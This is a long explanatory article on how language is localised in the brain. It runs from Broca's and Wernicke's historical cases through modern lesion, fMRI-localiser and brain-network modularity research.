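In 1861, scholars in Paris were arguing over whether speech is localized in the frontal lobes, as the phrenologist Franz Joseph Gall had claimed decades earlier. The physician Ernest Auburtin, who thought it was, had a patient with an open wound in his forehead after a suicide attempt. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* says that Auburtin tested the idea by pressing lightly on the wound with a blade. He reported that the man stopped speaking while the pressure lasted.

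Broca, a surgeon, attended the meeting where Auburtin presented this case. Just afterward, he met Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient with gangrene in his leg. Leborgne had lost his speech at 30 and had lived in the Bicêtre hospital for 21 years. He answered every question with the syllable "tan", usually twice, while varying his tone and gestures. He died within days, and at the autopsy Broca found damage on the surface of the left frontal lobe.

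A few months later Broca examined an 84-year-old man named Lelong, who had suffered a stroke the year before. *Paul Broca's historic cases* (Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues, 2007) reports that Lelong had five words left: *oui*, *non*, *toujours* ("always"), *tois* (for *trois*, "three", which he used for every number) and *Lelo*, for his own name. His brain was damaged in roughly the same place as Leborgne's, towards the back of the lowest fold of the left frontal lobe.

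Broca concluded that this fold "seems indispensable to the exercise of the faculty of articulate language". He believed both men understood what people said to them, so he thought they had lost speech but not language. He kept collecting cases, and within four years had noticed that the damage was nearly always on the left side. The region became known as Broca's area. Today researchers usually define it as two neighbouring patches of cortex, areas 44 and 45 on the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's numbered map of the brain.

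### Wernicke's patient and the model that grew from it

Wernicke published his account in 1874, when he was 26 and had three years of training in neurology. According to *Language and language disorders*, he described ten patients, but the idea of a second area for language came from only one of them, and he added another case later. The first of these patients was a 75-year-old woman who understood so little speech that some people thought she was deaf. She spoke a great deal but often could not find the right words. After she died, the only localised damage found was in the uppermost fold of the left temporal lobe, close to the part of the cortex that receives sound.

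Wernicke proposed that the region now named after him stores memories of how words sound, Broca's region stores memories of the movements that produce them, and nerve fibres connect the two. Tremblay and Dick (2016), in *Broca and Wernicke are Dead, or Moving Past the Classic Model*, point out that he was less of a modularist than his reputation suggests. He assigned only the most basic functions to specific areas, and thought that everything more complex, including concepts and thinking, depended on the fibres between them. Ludwig Lichtheim clarified the model in 1885, and the American neurologist Norman Geschwind revived it in the 1960s in the version that most textbooks present.

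In that version, repeating a word takes three steps. Wernicke's area recognises the word from its sound. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that arches from the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe, carries the result forward. Broca's area then prepares the movements of the mouth and throat.

Each step can fail, so the model predicts three disorders. Damage to Broca's area should impair speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area should impair understanding. Damage to the arcuate fasciculus should leave a person able to speak and understand but unable to repeat what others say. Neurologists call this last disorder conduction aphasia (aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage). *The Cortico-Cortical and Subcortical Circuits of the Human Brain Language Centers*, a 2026 review, still explains conduction aphasia this way.

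### The two aphasias

People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, and leave out many of the small words and word endings that carry grammar. A patient might describe a picture of a woman washing up while the sink overflows as "Woman… wash… water… floor." Leborgne and Lelong had an especially severe form, in which a patient can produce only the same few sounds or words.

People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, with normal rhythm and plenty of grammatical structure, but what they say is often wrong or empty and may include invented words. Describing the same picture, such a person might say, "She's doing the tarring there, and it's come round where they had it before, so that's gone over." People with this aphasia often don't notice their mistakes.

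Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia each affect both production and comprehension. Dronkers and colleagues include trouble understanding complex grammar among the symptoms of Broca's aphasia. A patient may know every word of "the boy that the girl pushed fell over" and still not know who pushed whom. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak easily but have trouble choosing the right words. *The anterior temporal lobes support residual comprehension in Wernicke’s aphasia* reports that these patients understand written words considerably better than spoken ones, and pictures better still. Part of their difficulty therefore seems to lie in analysing speech sounds rather than in understanding meaning.

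Patients with the same diagnosis also differ in their symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) advise against treating the types of aphasia as natural kinds, because the labels can hide large differences.

### What a dissociation can prove

The classic map relies on inferring how the brain is organised from the abilities patients lose. If damage to part A leaves someone unable to read but still able to speak, this is called a single dissociation. It might mean that part A serves reading, or only that reading is harder than speaking. If both abilities use one shared resource, and reading needs 60% of it while speaking needs 30%, any injury that leaves half the resource intact will abolish reading and spare speech, wherever the injury is.

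Damage to that shared resource could not produce the reverse pattern, so a second patient who can read but not speak after damage to part B rules out this explanation. This is why neuropsychologists so highly value such a pair of cases, called a double dissociation. Broca's aphasia impairs production and Wernicke's impairs comprehension, which looks like a double dissociation, but their symptoms overlap, so the example is imperfect.

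The inference from a double dissociation to two separate parts needs several assumptions:

- The two patients' brains had the same organisation before the injury. If one person's language depended on the right hemisphere and the other's on the left, comparing their injuries would be misleading.
- The injury removed something and left the rest working as before. Patients often develop new strategies, and their brains change during recovery.
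- The tests isolate the functions of interest. Describing a picture requires a person to recognise the objects in it, so poor vision can look like poor speech.
- The researcher did not pick out the two patients from a large group because they showed opposite patterns.

Suppose 200 patients are equally impaired at two tasks, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between a patient's two scores then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. By chance alone, about five patients will score at least 14 points lower on the first task than on the second, and about five will show the reverse. A researcher who picked out and published one case of each kind would appear to have found a double dissociation.

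Even a genuine double dissociation does not prove that modules exist, since damaged artificial networks without separate modules can also produce one, as Roll and colleagues note. But the greatest difficulty for the map of language has been the more basic one of locating the damage. Researchers need to know which region was damaged to infer what it does, and Broca could not see inside his patients' brains.

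### A second look at Broca's patients

Broca preserved the two brains in alcohol for a museum in Paris instead of dissecting them. He knew that Leborgne's injury went below the surface but could not tell how far. More than 140 years later, Dronkers and colleagues borrowed both brains from the museum and scanned them with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

Leborgne had lost the whole insula, an area of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and much of the tissue below it. The main bundle of fibres between the front and back of the hemisphere, which includes the arcuate fasciculus, was gone. In places the left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right. Even on the surface, the worst frontal damage was in front of what researchers now call Broca's area.

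Lelong's injury was much smaller. It affected only the rear part of Broca's area as it is now defined, but he also had small lesions in the same bundle of fibres. His brain had shrunk severely too, which fits Broca's note that Lelong had been in hospital with dementia for eight years before his stroke.

Broca's area as researchers now define it was not the main site of Leborgne's frontal damage, and most of it was intact in Lelong. But both men had damage to the fibres beneath the cortex. Dronkers and colleagues suggest that damage to the cortex alone would have caused milder problems, and that the deeper damage helps to explain why neither man recovered. Two patients are too few to confirm this, particularly when one had lost so much tissue and the other had dementia.

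### Damage to Broca's area without damage to its neighbours

To separate the effects of damage to the cortex from those of damage to the fibres, researchers need patients who have one without the other. Such patients are rare because a stroke tends to damage all the tissue that shares a blood supply. A blockage near the start of the artery that feeds Broca's area also cuts off blood to the surrounding regions.

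In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) studied 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe. All were at least three months past the stroke, and most were more than six months past it. Each person described a picture aloud for a minute, and the researchers scored the description on the number of correct and informative words, the grammar and the speed. They then measured the damage to nine regions, including both parts of Broca's area.

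On its own, damage to Broca's area accounted for about 19% of the variation in scores. Once the researchers controlled for the neighbouring regions, the injury's overall size and a few other factors, damage to Broca's area no longer predicted how well people spoke. The only region that did was a patch of white matter (tissue made of nerve fibres) near the front of the arcuate fasciculus. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence that an effect is absent, favoured no effect of damage to area 44 by more than eight to one, and an effect of the white matter damage by more than four to one.

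The researchers also compared small groups of patients with injuries of similar size. Scores of 60 or below count as impaired.

| Where damage exceeded 20% | Patients | Mean speech score |
|---|---|---|
| Area 44, the rear part of Broca's area | 7 | 62.9 |
| White matter near the arcuate fasciculus | 7 | 55.4 |
| Both | 8 | 55.5 |

The patients with damage mainly to area 44 did better than those with damage mainly to the fibres, and patients with both kinds did no worse than those with fibre damage alone. These results count against a possible defence of the classic view, that fibre damage is harmful because it cuts Broca's area off from the rest of the brain. If that were the cause, destroying the area itself should be at least as harmful.

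The comparison is weak because the groups are tiny and every patient with damage to Broca's area also had damage to a neighbouring region. The researchers also could not identify which tract was responsible, because several run close together above the insula. They restrict their conclusion to lasting impairments and do not dispute that Broca's area takes part in speech in a healthy brain.

Surgery provides another kind of evidence. After the study appeared, one letter to the journal asked in its title why researchers had neglected neurosurgery for so long. In *Reply*, Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) stressed the clinical importance of their own question of why speech recovers better in some stroke patients than in others. In *Dissociation of Broca's area from Broca's aphasia in patients undergoing neurosurgical resections*, John Andrews and colleagues (2022) tested the language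 of 289 patients soon after surgery and found Broca's aphasia in only 19. The aphasia was associated with removing tissue further back than Broca's area, mainly in the cortex that controls the mouth and face and in the nearby parietal lobe, and it usually improved within a month.

Evidence from operations can make Broca's area look less important than it is, however, for two reasons. Surgeons often test the cortex with weak electric currents while the patient is awake, and try to spare any spot where the current interrupts speech. A slow-growing tumour may also give the brain years to reorganise before surgery. Neither problem applies to strokes, and the stroke evidence also suggests that damage to Broca's area alone rarely causes lasting Broca's aphasia, so this conclusion is fairly secure.

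### What Broca's area does

Dronkers and colleagues note that people with a new injury confined to Broca's area are often mute or speak with distortions for a few weeks, and then recover quickly. They infer that the area helps to control the muscles of speech. Ev Fedorenko, a neuroscientist who studies language at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds a similar view. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), she says that Broca's area plans the movements of articulation and is not a language region. Her evidence is that it is just as active when a person speaks nonsense words. She places language itself in a separate network, identified by brain imaging, which is also partly in the left frontal lobe.

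Other researchers think Broca's area is involved in grammar. Peter Hagoort, whose model Tremblay and Dick discuss, assigns it a role in "unification", or combining words into larger structures. Some of the evidence for a role in grammar comes from primary progressive aphasia, a group of diseases in which brain tissue slowly wastes away and language fails first. In one form, described in *Abnormal language-related oscillatory responses in primary progressive aphasia*, the fold that contains Broca's area degenerates and patients can no longer produce grammatical sentences. In another form, the left temporal lobe degenerates and patients no longer know what words mean, but their grammar and fluency remain relatively good.

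That contrast comes close to a double dissociation between grammar and word meaning. But in *The Wernicke conundrum revisited*, Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues (2021) review many stroke studies and find that damage to Broca's area does not reliably impair the understanding of sentences. In their own sample of 92 stroke survivors, ungrammatical speech was associated with damage to a different fold of the frontal lobe, just above the one that contains Broca's area.

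Fedorenko's account faces a difficulty too. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues point out that imaging studies usually link articulation to cortex behind Broca's area. They cite evidence that area 44 helps process the sounds of words and area 45 their meanings. A small study, *Mapping spoken language and cognitive deficits in post-stroke aphasia*, even links Broca's area to nonverbal problem-solving, though it advises caution because of its sample.

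These findings are less contradictory if Broca's area is several areas. Its cells and connections vary across it, and people can easily use the same name for different tissue. An injury that damages several small areas at once will then produce a mixture of symptoms that damage to any one of them would not. There is strong evidence that the region contributes to speech, but neither the articulation account nor the grammar account explains everything researchers have found there.

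### Comprehension and Wernicke's area

Evidence also challenges the other half of the map. In *The Wernicke conundrum and the anatomy of language comprehension*, Mesulam, Thompson and colleagues (2015) measured the wasting of the cortex in 72 patients with primary progressive aphasia and compared it with their performance on two tests. The word comprehension test made heavy demands on vocabulary. The sentence comprehension test used common words such as "boy", "dog" and "chase" in less usual orders, as in passive sentences, so that the main difficulty was working out who did what to whom.

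Patients with wasting in Wernicke's area had no particular trouble with words and very little with sentences, though they should have done badly on both tests if the area were the centre of comprehension. Difficulty with words went with wasting at the front tip of the temporal lobe, several centimetres from Wernicke's area, while difficulty with sentences went with wasting in the frontal and parietal lobes. Mesulam and colleagues concluded that probably no area of the cortex is equally critical for both. A later study of 73 patients, *Word comprehension in temporal cortex and Wernicke area* (Mesulam, Rader and colleagues, 2019), found that Wernicke's area was critical for repeating speech but had only a supporting role in comprehension.

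Mesulam and colleagues suggested that strokes in this region so often destroy comprehension because they also cut the fibres underneath. Cutting some fibres would disconnect the tip of the temporal lobe and impair the understanding of words, while cutting others would disconnect the frontal lobe and impair the understanding of sentences. On this account, a single stroke that interrupts these two separate systems looks like damage to one comprehension centre.

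Matchin and colleagues tested the proposal in people with strokes in the left hemisphere, using scans that estimate which connections are missing. Trouble with words (in 180 people) and trouble with complex sentences (in about 130) were both associated with damage to the same middle and rear parts of the temporal lobe, largely as the classic model holds. Disconnection of the frontal lobe did not explain the trouble with sentences. But both kinds of trouble were also associated with disconnection of the tip of the temporal lobe, an important region that the classic map leaves out.

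The disagreement arises partly because the diseases damage the brain differently. As *Primary progressive aphasia* explains, a stroke destroys cortex and deeper tissue abruptly and completely, while the progressive disease removes nerve cells gradually. A stroke can therefore exaggerate the importance of cortex that lies above a major tract. A slow disease can make a region look unimportant, because its surviving cells still function or other regions have had time to take over. The site of worst wasting may also be a poor guide to where function has failed. Behn, Barbieri and colleagues (2025), in *Anterior temporal lobe, word comprehension, and physiology of atrophy*, observe that researchers have assumed the two sites match without testing this rigorously.

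Neither group of patients provides evidence for a single, self-contained centre for comprehension. The stroke evidence does suggest that the rear temporal lobe is important for comprehension. Matchin and colleagues have the stronger case on sentence comprehension, because their scans should have shown a disconnected frontal lobe.

### The argument for dropping the names

Tremblay and Dick conclude that researchers should abandon both the classic model and the terms "Broca's area" and "Wernicke's area". In late 2015 they surveyed 159 people who work on language and the brain. Only 2% thought the classic model was the best available theory, and 90% considered it outdated. Nearly half of all respondents still found it useful as a rough guide.

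The respondents disagreed about where the areas are. Half equated Broca's area with areas 44 and 45, while 23% included the entire fold. For Wernicke's area, no definition received more than 30% of the votes, and only 8% chose the one Wernicke himself drew in 1881. Two studies that report damage "in Wernicke's area" may therefore be describing different tissue.

Geschwind's version of the classic model has only one tract, but Tremblay and Dick list several others that join the frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital lobes and may serve language, as well as circuits through structures deep in the brain. The classic model also does not explain language problems that follow damage to the thalamus or cerebellum.

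A survey measures opinion, and disagreement about a name does not prove that the tissue has no special function. Tremblay and Dick also suspect that much of language relies on general-purpose brain systems, which Fedorenko rejects. Tremblay and Dick's case against the map does not depend on that suspicion, because a two-part model with one connection is too simple for the lesion evidence even if some brain tissue specialises in language.

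### Recovery and reorganisation

Many people regain some language in the months after a stroke, so the injured tissue was not the only tissue that could support it. *Neural Resources Supporting Language Production vs. Comprehension in Chronic Post-stroke Aphasia* combines imaging results from 21 comprehension tasks in people with lasting aphasia. It identifies nine regions of consistent activity, seven in the damaged left hemisphere and two in the right. Adults therefore seem to rely mainly on what survives of the original system, with some help from the right hemisphere. However, activity alone does not prove that a region is helping, and these patients had by definition not recovered fully.

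The quick return of speech after damage to Broca's area is probably a case of degeneracy. The speech problems of the first weeks suggest that the area normally contributes to speech, and the recovery suggests that other areas can take over its role. Whether Broca's area seems essential or unnecessary for speech therefore depends on whether patients are tested in the first week or a year later.

Infants can recover from far more brain damage than adults can. Elissa Newport and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied teenagers and young adults who had a stroke around birth in the left-hemisphere areas that normally process sentences. An adult with a similar injury would probably have severe aphasia, but these participants understood sentences as well as their healthy siblings. In almost all of them, sentence processing had developed in the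 right hemisphere, in frontal and temporal areas that mirror the usual ones on the left.

The right hemisphere usually helps people recognise emotion in a voice, and the participants could still do this normally. Language and the recognition of vocal emotion shared the hemisphere but used partly separate areas of it. Some of the participants' abilities outside language were impaired, so the reorganisation had not fully compensated for the injury.

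Greta Tuckute and colleagues, including Fedorenko, describe a more extreme case in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (2022). A woman they call EG was born without a left temporal lobe. Her language is intact, and her right hemisphere contains a complete language network similar to those in the left hemispheres of 145 other people.

EG's left frontal lobe is present, but it did not respond to language in either of two scanning sessions three years apart. It did respond to other demanding mental tasks, so the tissue works. The team infers that the frontal language areas develop only if they have temporal language areas to connect with. A single case can't establish that, since an early injury might have affected the left frontal lobe in other ways.

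Both studies are evidence against the idea that the brain has one fixed site for language from birth. They are also evidence against the idea that any piece of cortex can take on language, because language moved to the mirror image of its usual location rather than to whichever tissue was free. The two hemispheres seem to be nearly interchangeable for language at birth. Adults recover less well, plausibly because each hemisphere has specialised by then and the right is less able to take over the work of the left. If so, the brain loses some robustness as it specialises.

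### Lesions as evidence for modules

Lesions show which parts of the brain an ability depends on, but a lost ability is not necessarily the function of the damaged part. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that howls after someone removes a component. The component was not necessarily a "howl suppressor", since removing it may have disrupted the rest of the circuit. Similarly, a person who stops speaking after a brain injury may have lost the ability to find words, plan movements, hold a sentence in mind or coordinate all three.

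Lesions provide evidence mainly about functional modularity. They provide little evidence about structural modularity, because an impairment can follow from damage to a dense cluster of neurons, to a tract between clusters or to a hub that many systems share. For example, if damage to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres, is enough to impair speech, then speech may depend on a set of connected regions rather than a single centre.

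Blood vessels also limit what researchers can learn from strokes. Two pieces of tissue that share an artery tend to die together, whether or not they do the same job. Among Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues' patients, damage to two neighbouring parts of the arcuate fasciculus was correlated at 0.92, so no statistical method could reliably separate their effects. Separating them would require patients with damage to only one of the two parts, not just more patients of the same kind.

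The size of natural injuries is another obstacle. If all the tissue of Fedorenko's language network were in one lump, it would be about the size of a strawberry. The injuries in Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues' study averaged 25 cubic centimetres, about the size of a large strawberry, even though they had selected patients with fairly limited damage. Strokes can therefore help show that language depends much more on some parts of the brain than on others, but the damage they cause is usually too large to show whether grammar and word meaning have separate places within the language tissue.

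## Imaging and connection maps of intact brains

Most strokes damage too much tissue to show how language functions are divided among brain areas, so researchers also scan healthy people. They measure which parts of the brain become more active during a task, which is evidence about functional specialisation. They also treat the brain as a graph and look for densely linked groups of regions.

### Finding the language areas in one person

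Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the oxygen content of blood. When neurons become active, fresh blood flows to them over the next few seconds, so the signal is slow and indirect. The scanner records it in blocks of tissue called voxels, which are usually 2 or 3 millimetres across and contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

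Reading a sentence takes eyesight and attention as well as language. A localiser separates these by comparing two conditions that differ mainly in the function of interest. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, showed people sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords, one item at a time. Both require seeing and decoding letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The voxels that respond more strongly to sentences are each person's language areas, and researchers can then measure how the same voxels respond to a new task.

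An older method, still in common use, aligns the brains of all the participants and averages the activity at each position. But the language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, and they don't follow the folds of the cortex closely enough for alignment to correct this. Suppose one position falls inside the language areas of four people out of ten. If it responds to sentences with a strength of 1 in those four and 0 in the others, the average response is 0.4. If the same position belongs to an area for difficult tasks in the other six people, the average will show a response to both language and difficulty, even though nobody in the group has tissue that responds to both.

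Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, found in their own data that the effects they were studying were much weaker when they used regions defined for a whole group than when they located the regions in each person.

Fedorenko's laboratory has scanned about 1,400 people. She told Quanta Magazine that most have three language areas on the side of the left frontal lobe and a couple more along the middle of the temporal lobe. The localiser finds much the same areas in a person on different days, and whether the person reads or listens. Researchers can also find the network without a language task. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* identified it in individuals by grouping regions whose activity rose and fell together. Those regions then responded selectively to meaningful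 sentences, while neighbouring networks responded little or became less active. The localiser therefore seems to detect a real division in the brain rather than one created by the choice of test conditions.

### Four networks and their tasks

Researchers have used localisers to find networks for other kinds of thinking too.

| Network | Main location | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Left frontal and temporal lobes | Sentences against lists of nonwords |
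| Multiple-demand | Frontal and parietal lobes on both sides | A hard version of a task against an easy one |
| Theory-of-mind | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and along the midline | Stories about false beliefs against stories about outdated photographs |
| Intuitive-physics | Frontal and parietal lobes on both sides | Judging where a tower of blocks will fall against judging its colours |

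The multiple-demand network helps control attention and behaviour, and it becomes more active as many different tasks get harder. It also responds to many kinds of unexpected events. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that some of its areas lie very close to language areas, so averaging results across people can easily mix up the two. A grammatical mistake is an unexpected event, so an area that responds to one may be reacting to the surprise rather than analysing grammar.

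The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want. In a typical test story, someone looks for her keys where she left them, unaware that a friend has moved them. In the control story, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both stories require the reader to keep an outdated version of a scene separate from the current one, but only the first requires thinking about what someone believes.

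Jason Fischer and colleagues identified the intuitive-physics network in 2016 using videos of unstable block towers. Viewers judged either where the blocks would land or whether more of them were blue or yellow. The network partly overlaps with the multiple-demand network, so it is less distinct than the language network.

*A Tri-network Model of Human Semantic Processing* (Xu, He and Bi, 2017) lists results in which brain areas that responded more strongly to sentences than to nonwords did not respond in contrasts designed to detect arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control or music. The scans contradicted Fedorenko's initial expectation that some language areas would process hierarchical structure of any kind, including that of mathematics and music.

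Computer code is a harder test, because it has a vocabulary and grammar and people read it for meaning. In 2020, Anna Ivanova and colleagues gave people short problems written either as code or as ordinary sentences. Code strongly engaged the multiple-demand network. The language areas responded strongly to the sentences but only weakly or not at all to the code.

Activity alone can't show which brain regions a task depends on, but evidence from patients with brain damage agrees with the imaging results. According to Shain and colleagues, damage to the language network impairs speaking and understanding language but leaves many other complex abilities intact. The separation between language and other kinds of thought is therefore well supported.

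### The search for separate areas for grammar and meaning

The language network might contain smaller modules. Many neuroscientists have proposed that one of its areas specialises in syntax, the rules for combining words. They disagree about whether that area is in the frontal lobe or in the front or back of the temporal lobe.

Fedorenko's group first looked for such an area with four kinds of text: normal sentences, lists of unconnected words, "Jabberwocky" sentences (real grammar but invented words) and lists of invented words. An area that handled only syntax should respond as strongly to a Jabberwocky sentence as to a real one. The group found no such area, as every part of the network that was sensitive to sentence structure was at least as sensitive to word meanings.

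People don't normally read invented words, so in 2020 the group ran three experiments with more natural material. Two of the 49 participants took part in both the first and third experiments.

- In the first experiment, 22 people read ten-word sentences. Some contained a verb that made no sense in context, and others a verb with the wrong grammatical form.
- In the second, 14 people read pairs of sentences. The brain responds less to something repeated, so an area for syntax should respond again when the structure changes but the words stay the same.
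- In the third, 15 people judged whether two sentences meant the same thing when they differed either in a word or in word order.

All the language areas responded to both grammar and word meaning in every experiment. Some responded more strongly to meaning, but none responded more strongly to grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues also tested whether a few voxels within a larger area responded more strongly to grammar. They used part of the data to pick the voxels that seemed to show this difference most, then tested those voxels on the rest of the data. The difference did not appear consistently.

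These results conflict with an influential 2011 experiment by Christophe Pallier, Anne-Dominique Devauchelle and Stanislas Dehaene. Participants read 12-word strings that ranged from unconnected words, through several short phrases, to a complete sentence. Activity increased with phrase length. In frontal and rear temporal areas, it increased just as much when the words were invented, which suggested that these areas process pure syntax. In other areas, it increased only with real words.

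Shain and colleagues criticise the design because different people read the real and the invented words, so a difference between the groups could look like a difference between the conditions, or hide one. The 2011 team also used the same data to choose regions and to measure their responses. Shain and colleagues ran three similar experiments with 74 people and avoided these problems. They confirmed that longer phrases produce more activity, but in every language area real words produced a stronger response or a steeper increase than invented ones. The effect of length also appeared with fragments that aren't complete phrases, such as "over the floodlit".

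### Evidence for finer or wider divisions

Critics might object that the localiser favours overlap, because sentences differ from nonwords in both grammar and meaning, and the voxels with the largest difference may be those that handle both. Shain and colleagues reply that a pure syntax area would also respond much more to sentences than to nonwords, because nonword lists have hardly any syntax. They add that narrower contrasts have not revealed such an area, and that some of the key 2011 results failed to replicate even in the 2011 team's own regions. These are strong reasons to doubt that whole areas specialise in syntax.

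This evidence is weaker against finer divisions. A single voxel can hold separate groups of neurons for grammar and meaning. The two functions could also use the same neurons in different ways, like tasks that occupy different subspaces of one layer in an artificial network. Failing to find a syntax area is therefore not evidence that the brain has no separate process for syntax.

Some researchers have isolated syntax by holding meaning as constant as possible. They use magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons and can follow changes within thousandths of a second. *Left posterior temporal cortex is sensitive to syntax* (Matar, Dirani and colleagues, 2021) used Arabic, in which adding "the" to one or both of the words "chair purple" changes the structure but barely affects the concept. *Lists with and without Syntax* (Law and Pylkkänen, 2021) compared the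 same three nouns inside a sentence and inside a longer list. Activity was stronger when the nouns were in a sentence, beginning about a quarter of a second after a word appeared.

Both experiments show that the brain responds to syntax when meaning hardly changes, but not that the responding area ignores meaning, as a syntax module would. The Arabic study does, however, agree with one exception in Shain and colleagues' results. In the rear temporal area, phrase length had about the same effect for real and invented words, although real words produced more activity overall. *The internal architecture of language*, from Fedorenko's own laboratory, EvLab, interprets this to mean that the area handles word meanings and sentence structure but not the combined meaning of a phrase. A second exception was an area near the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, which responded to phrase length only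 with real words.

Others argue that language uses more of the brain than the localiser finds. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity* used language models to predict people's brain activity as they processed continuous text. Models trained on either grammatical or semantic information fitted activity in a wide network, though the balance between the two varied by region. With complete text, the fit extended to the right hemisphere and to parts of the frontal and parietal lobes outside the core language areas. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke* also gives a longer list of regions active in nearly every language task.

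The choice of task and control probably explains much of this difference. The longer list comes from comparisons with simple conditions that mainly require attention or perception, so it also includes areas that help with memory or difficult tasks. To follow a story, a listener must track events and characters over many sentences, whereas Fedorenko says the language network handles chunks of at most eight to ten words. A region can therefore contribute to understanding a story without specialising in language.

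### Turning a brain into a graph

A localiser finds areas with a function that the researcher chose in advance, but graph analysis doesn't require that choice. Researchers divide the brain into regions, treat each as a node, and draw edges between regions that seem to be connected.

Researchers can estimate edges from white matter by tracking the movement of water, which travels more easily along nerve fibres than across them. More often, they use fMRI to scan people lying still for several minutes, then calculate how closely the activity of each pair of regions rises and falls together. They keep only the strongest correlations as edges. In *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2009), this left about 337 of the 4,005 possible edges between 90 regions.

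Two regions with no fibres between them may have correlated activity because a third region drives both. A group of regions identified by correlated activity is therefore only indirect evidence of structural modularity.

Researchers usually find groups, or communities, by searching for the division with the highest Q. He and colleagues found five communities and a Q of 0.66. One combined regions for movement, touch and hearing. Another contained the visual regions, and a third contained frontal and parietal regions associated with attention. The fourth consisted mostly of the default network, which is more active at rest than during many tasks, and the fifth of deeper structures and regions associated with emotion and memory.

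Q subtracts the share of edges expected by chance, but researchers still need to compare a network's Q with the Q of random networks. A random network can be divided in very many ways, and some divisions will have more internal edges than average by luck. A search for the best division will find one of these, so even a random network can have a Q well above zero.

| Network | Q | Standard deviations above random networks |
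|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 90 regions | 0.66 | 45.3 |
| The default community, analysed alone | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| The movement and hearing community, analysed alone | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| Niu and colleagues, 46 measuring points, averaged over thresholds | 0.28 | 15.6 |

The last row comes from *Revealing Topological Organization of Human Brain Functional Networks* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2012), which measured blood oxygen in 15 adults by shining light through their scalps. Each brain network in the table is clearly more modular than chance, but the last column does not measure how modular it is, because Q varies less between large random networks than between small ones. The same difference from chance therefore counts as more standard deviations in a larger network.

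### Why Q depends on threshold and resolution

Niu and colleagues found that Q fell steadily as they counted weaker correlations as edges, in both real and random networks. The strongest correlations tend to lie within communities, while weaker ones often link different communities. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one edge, Q is about 0.36. If a lower threshold for the same brain adds three more edges between the triangles, the Q of that division falls to 0.10.

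No threshold is inherently correct. Chen, Necus and colleagues (2021), in *The functional brain favours segregated modular connectivity at old age*, chose the one at which the real network's Q exceeded that of random networks by the most. This kept 3.24% of the possible edges in one set of scans, divided into 451 regions, and 5.11% in another, divided into 177. Q values from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used similar regions and kept a similar share of edges.

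Maximising Q can also merge small communities, depending on the size of the whole network. If the two triangles form a network of their own, counting them as one group lowers Q from 0.36 to 0. If they are part of a larger network but have no edges to the rest of it, counting them as one group raises Q once the whole network has 25 edges or more. An edge between any two small groups is less likely to occur by chance in a larger network, so a single edge is enough to make them look connected.

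A similar effect may have occurred in He and colleagues' data. When they analysed the movement and hearing community alone, it split into one group for movement and touch and another for hearing. The default community split into three. He and colleagues suggest that brain communities contain smaller ones, and if so, no single number of communities is right. Chen and colleagues say that most studies report between three and ten communities.

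### Damage to hubs

Regions also differ in how they connect to communities. A local hub has many edges within its own community, while a connector has edges to several. Researchers measure the second property with the participation coefficient:

P = 1 − Σ (kₛ/k)²

Here k is the number of edges a region has, kₛ is the number that lead to community s, and the sum runs over all communities. If a region has 12 edges, all within its own community, P is 0. If it has three edges to each of four communities, P is 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75.

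Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated damage on maps of the brain's white matter in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*. According to the review *Whole-Brain Network Models*, disruption was greatest after the loss of the most central nodes.

Gratton, Nomura and colleagues (2012), in *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption*, tested whether real injuries have similar effects. They scanned 35 patients with damage from strokes, tumours or head injuries, and used 24 healthy people to identify which regions are normally connectors or local hubs. The more damage a patient had to connectors, the lower the Q of the patient's whole network. Damage to local hubs had no such relationship with Q. The disruption extended to the uninjured hemisphere.

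The patients averaged 60 years old and the healthy participants 24, so age might explain some of the overall difference between the groups. The result for connectors is more secure because it comes from comparing patients with one another.

Its direction was unexpected. Connectors link communities, so deleting them from a simulated network normally raises Q, just as removing the edge between the two triangles raises Q from 0.36 to 0.5. Tao and Rapp (2021), in *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, argue that simulations capture the immediate loss but not how the rest of the brain changes afterwards. They studied 25 people who had had a stroke, on average more than six years earlier. For comparison, they simulated each patient's lesion by deleting the same regions from the networks of healthy people of similar age. The patients' networks differed from the simulated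 ones and had different hubs. Reorganisation after the stroke is a plausible explanation, but Tao and Rapp did not scan the patients before their strokes or track the changes over time.

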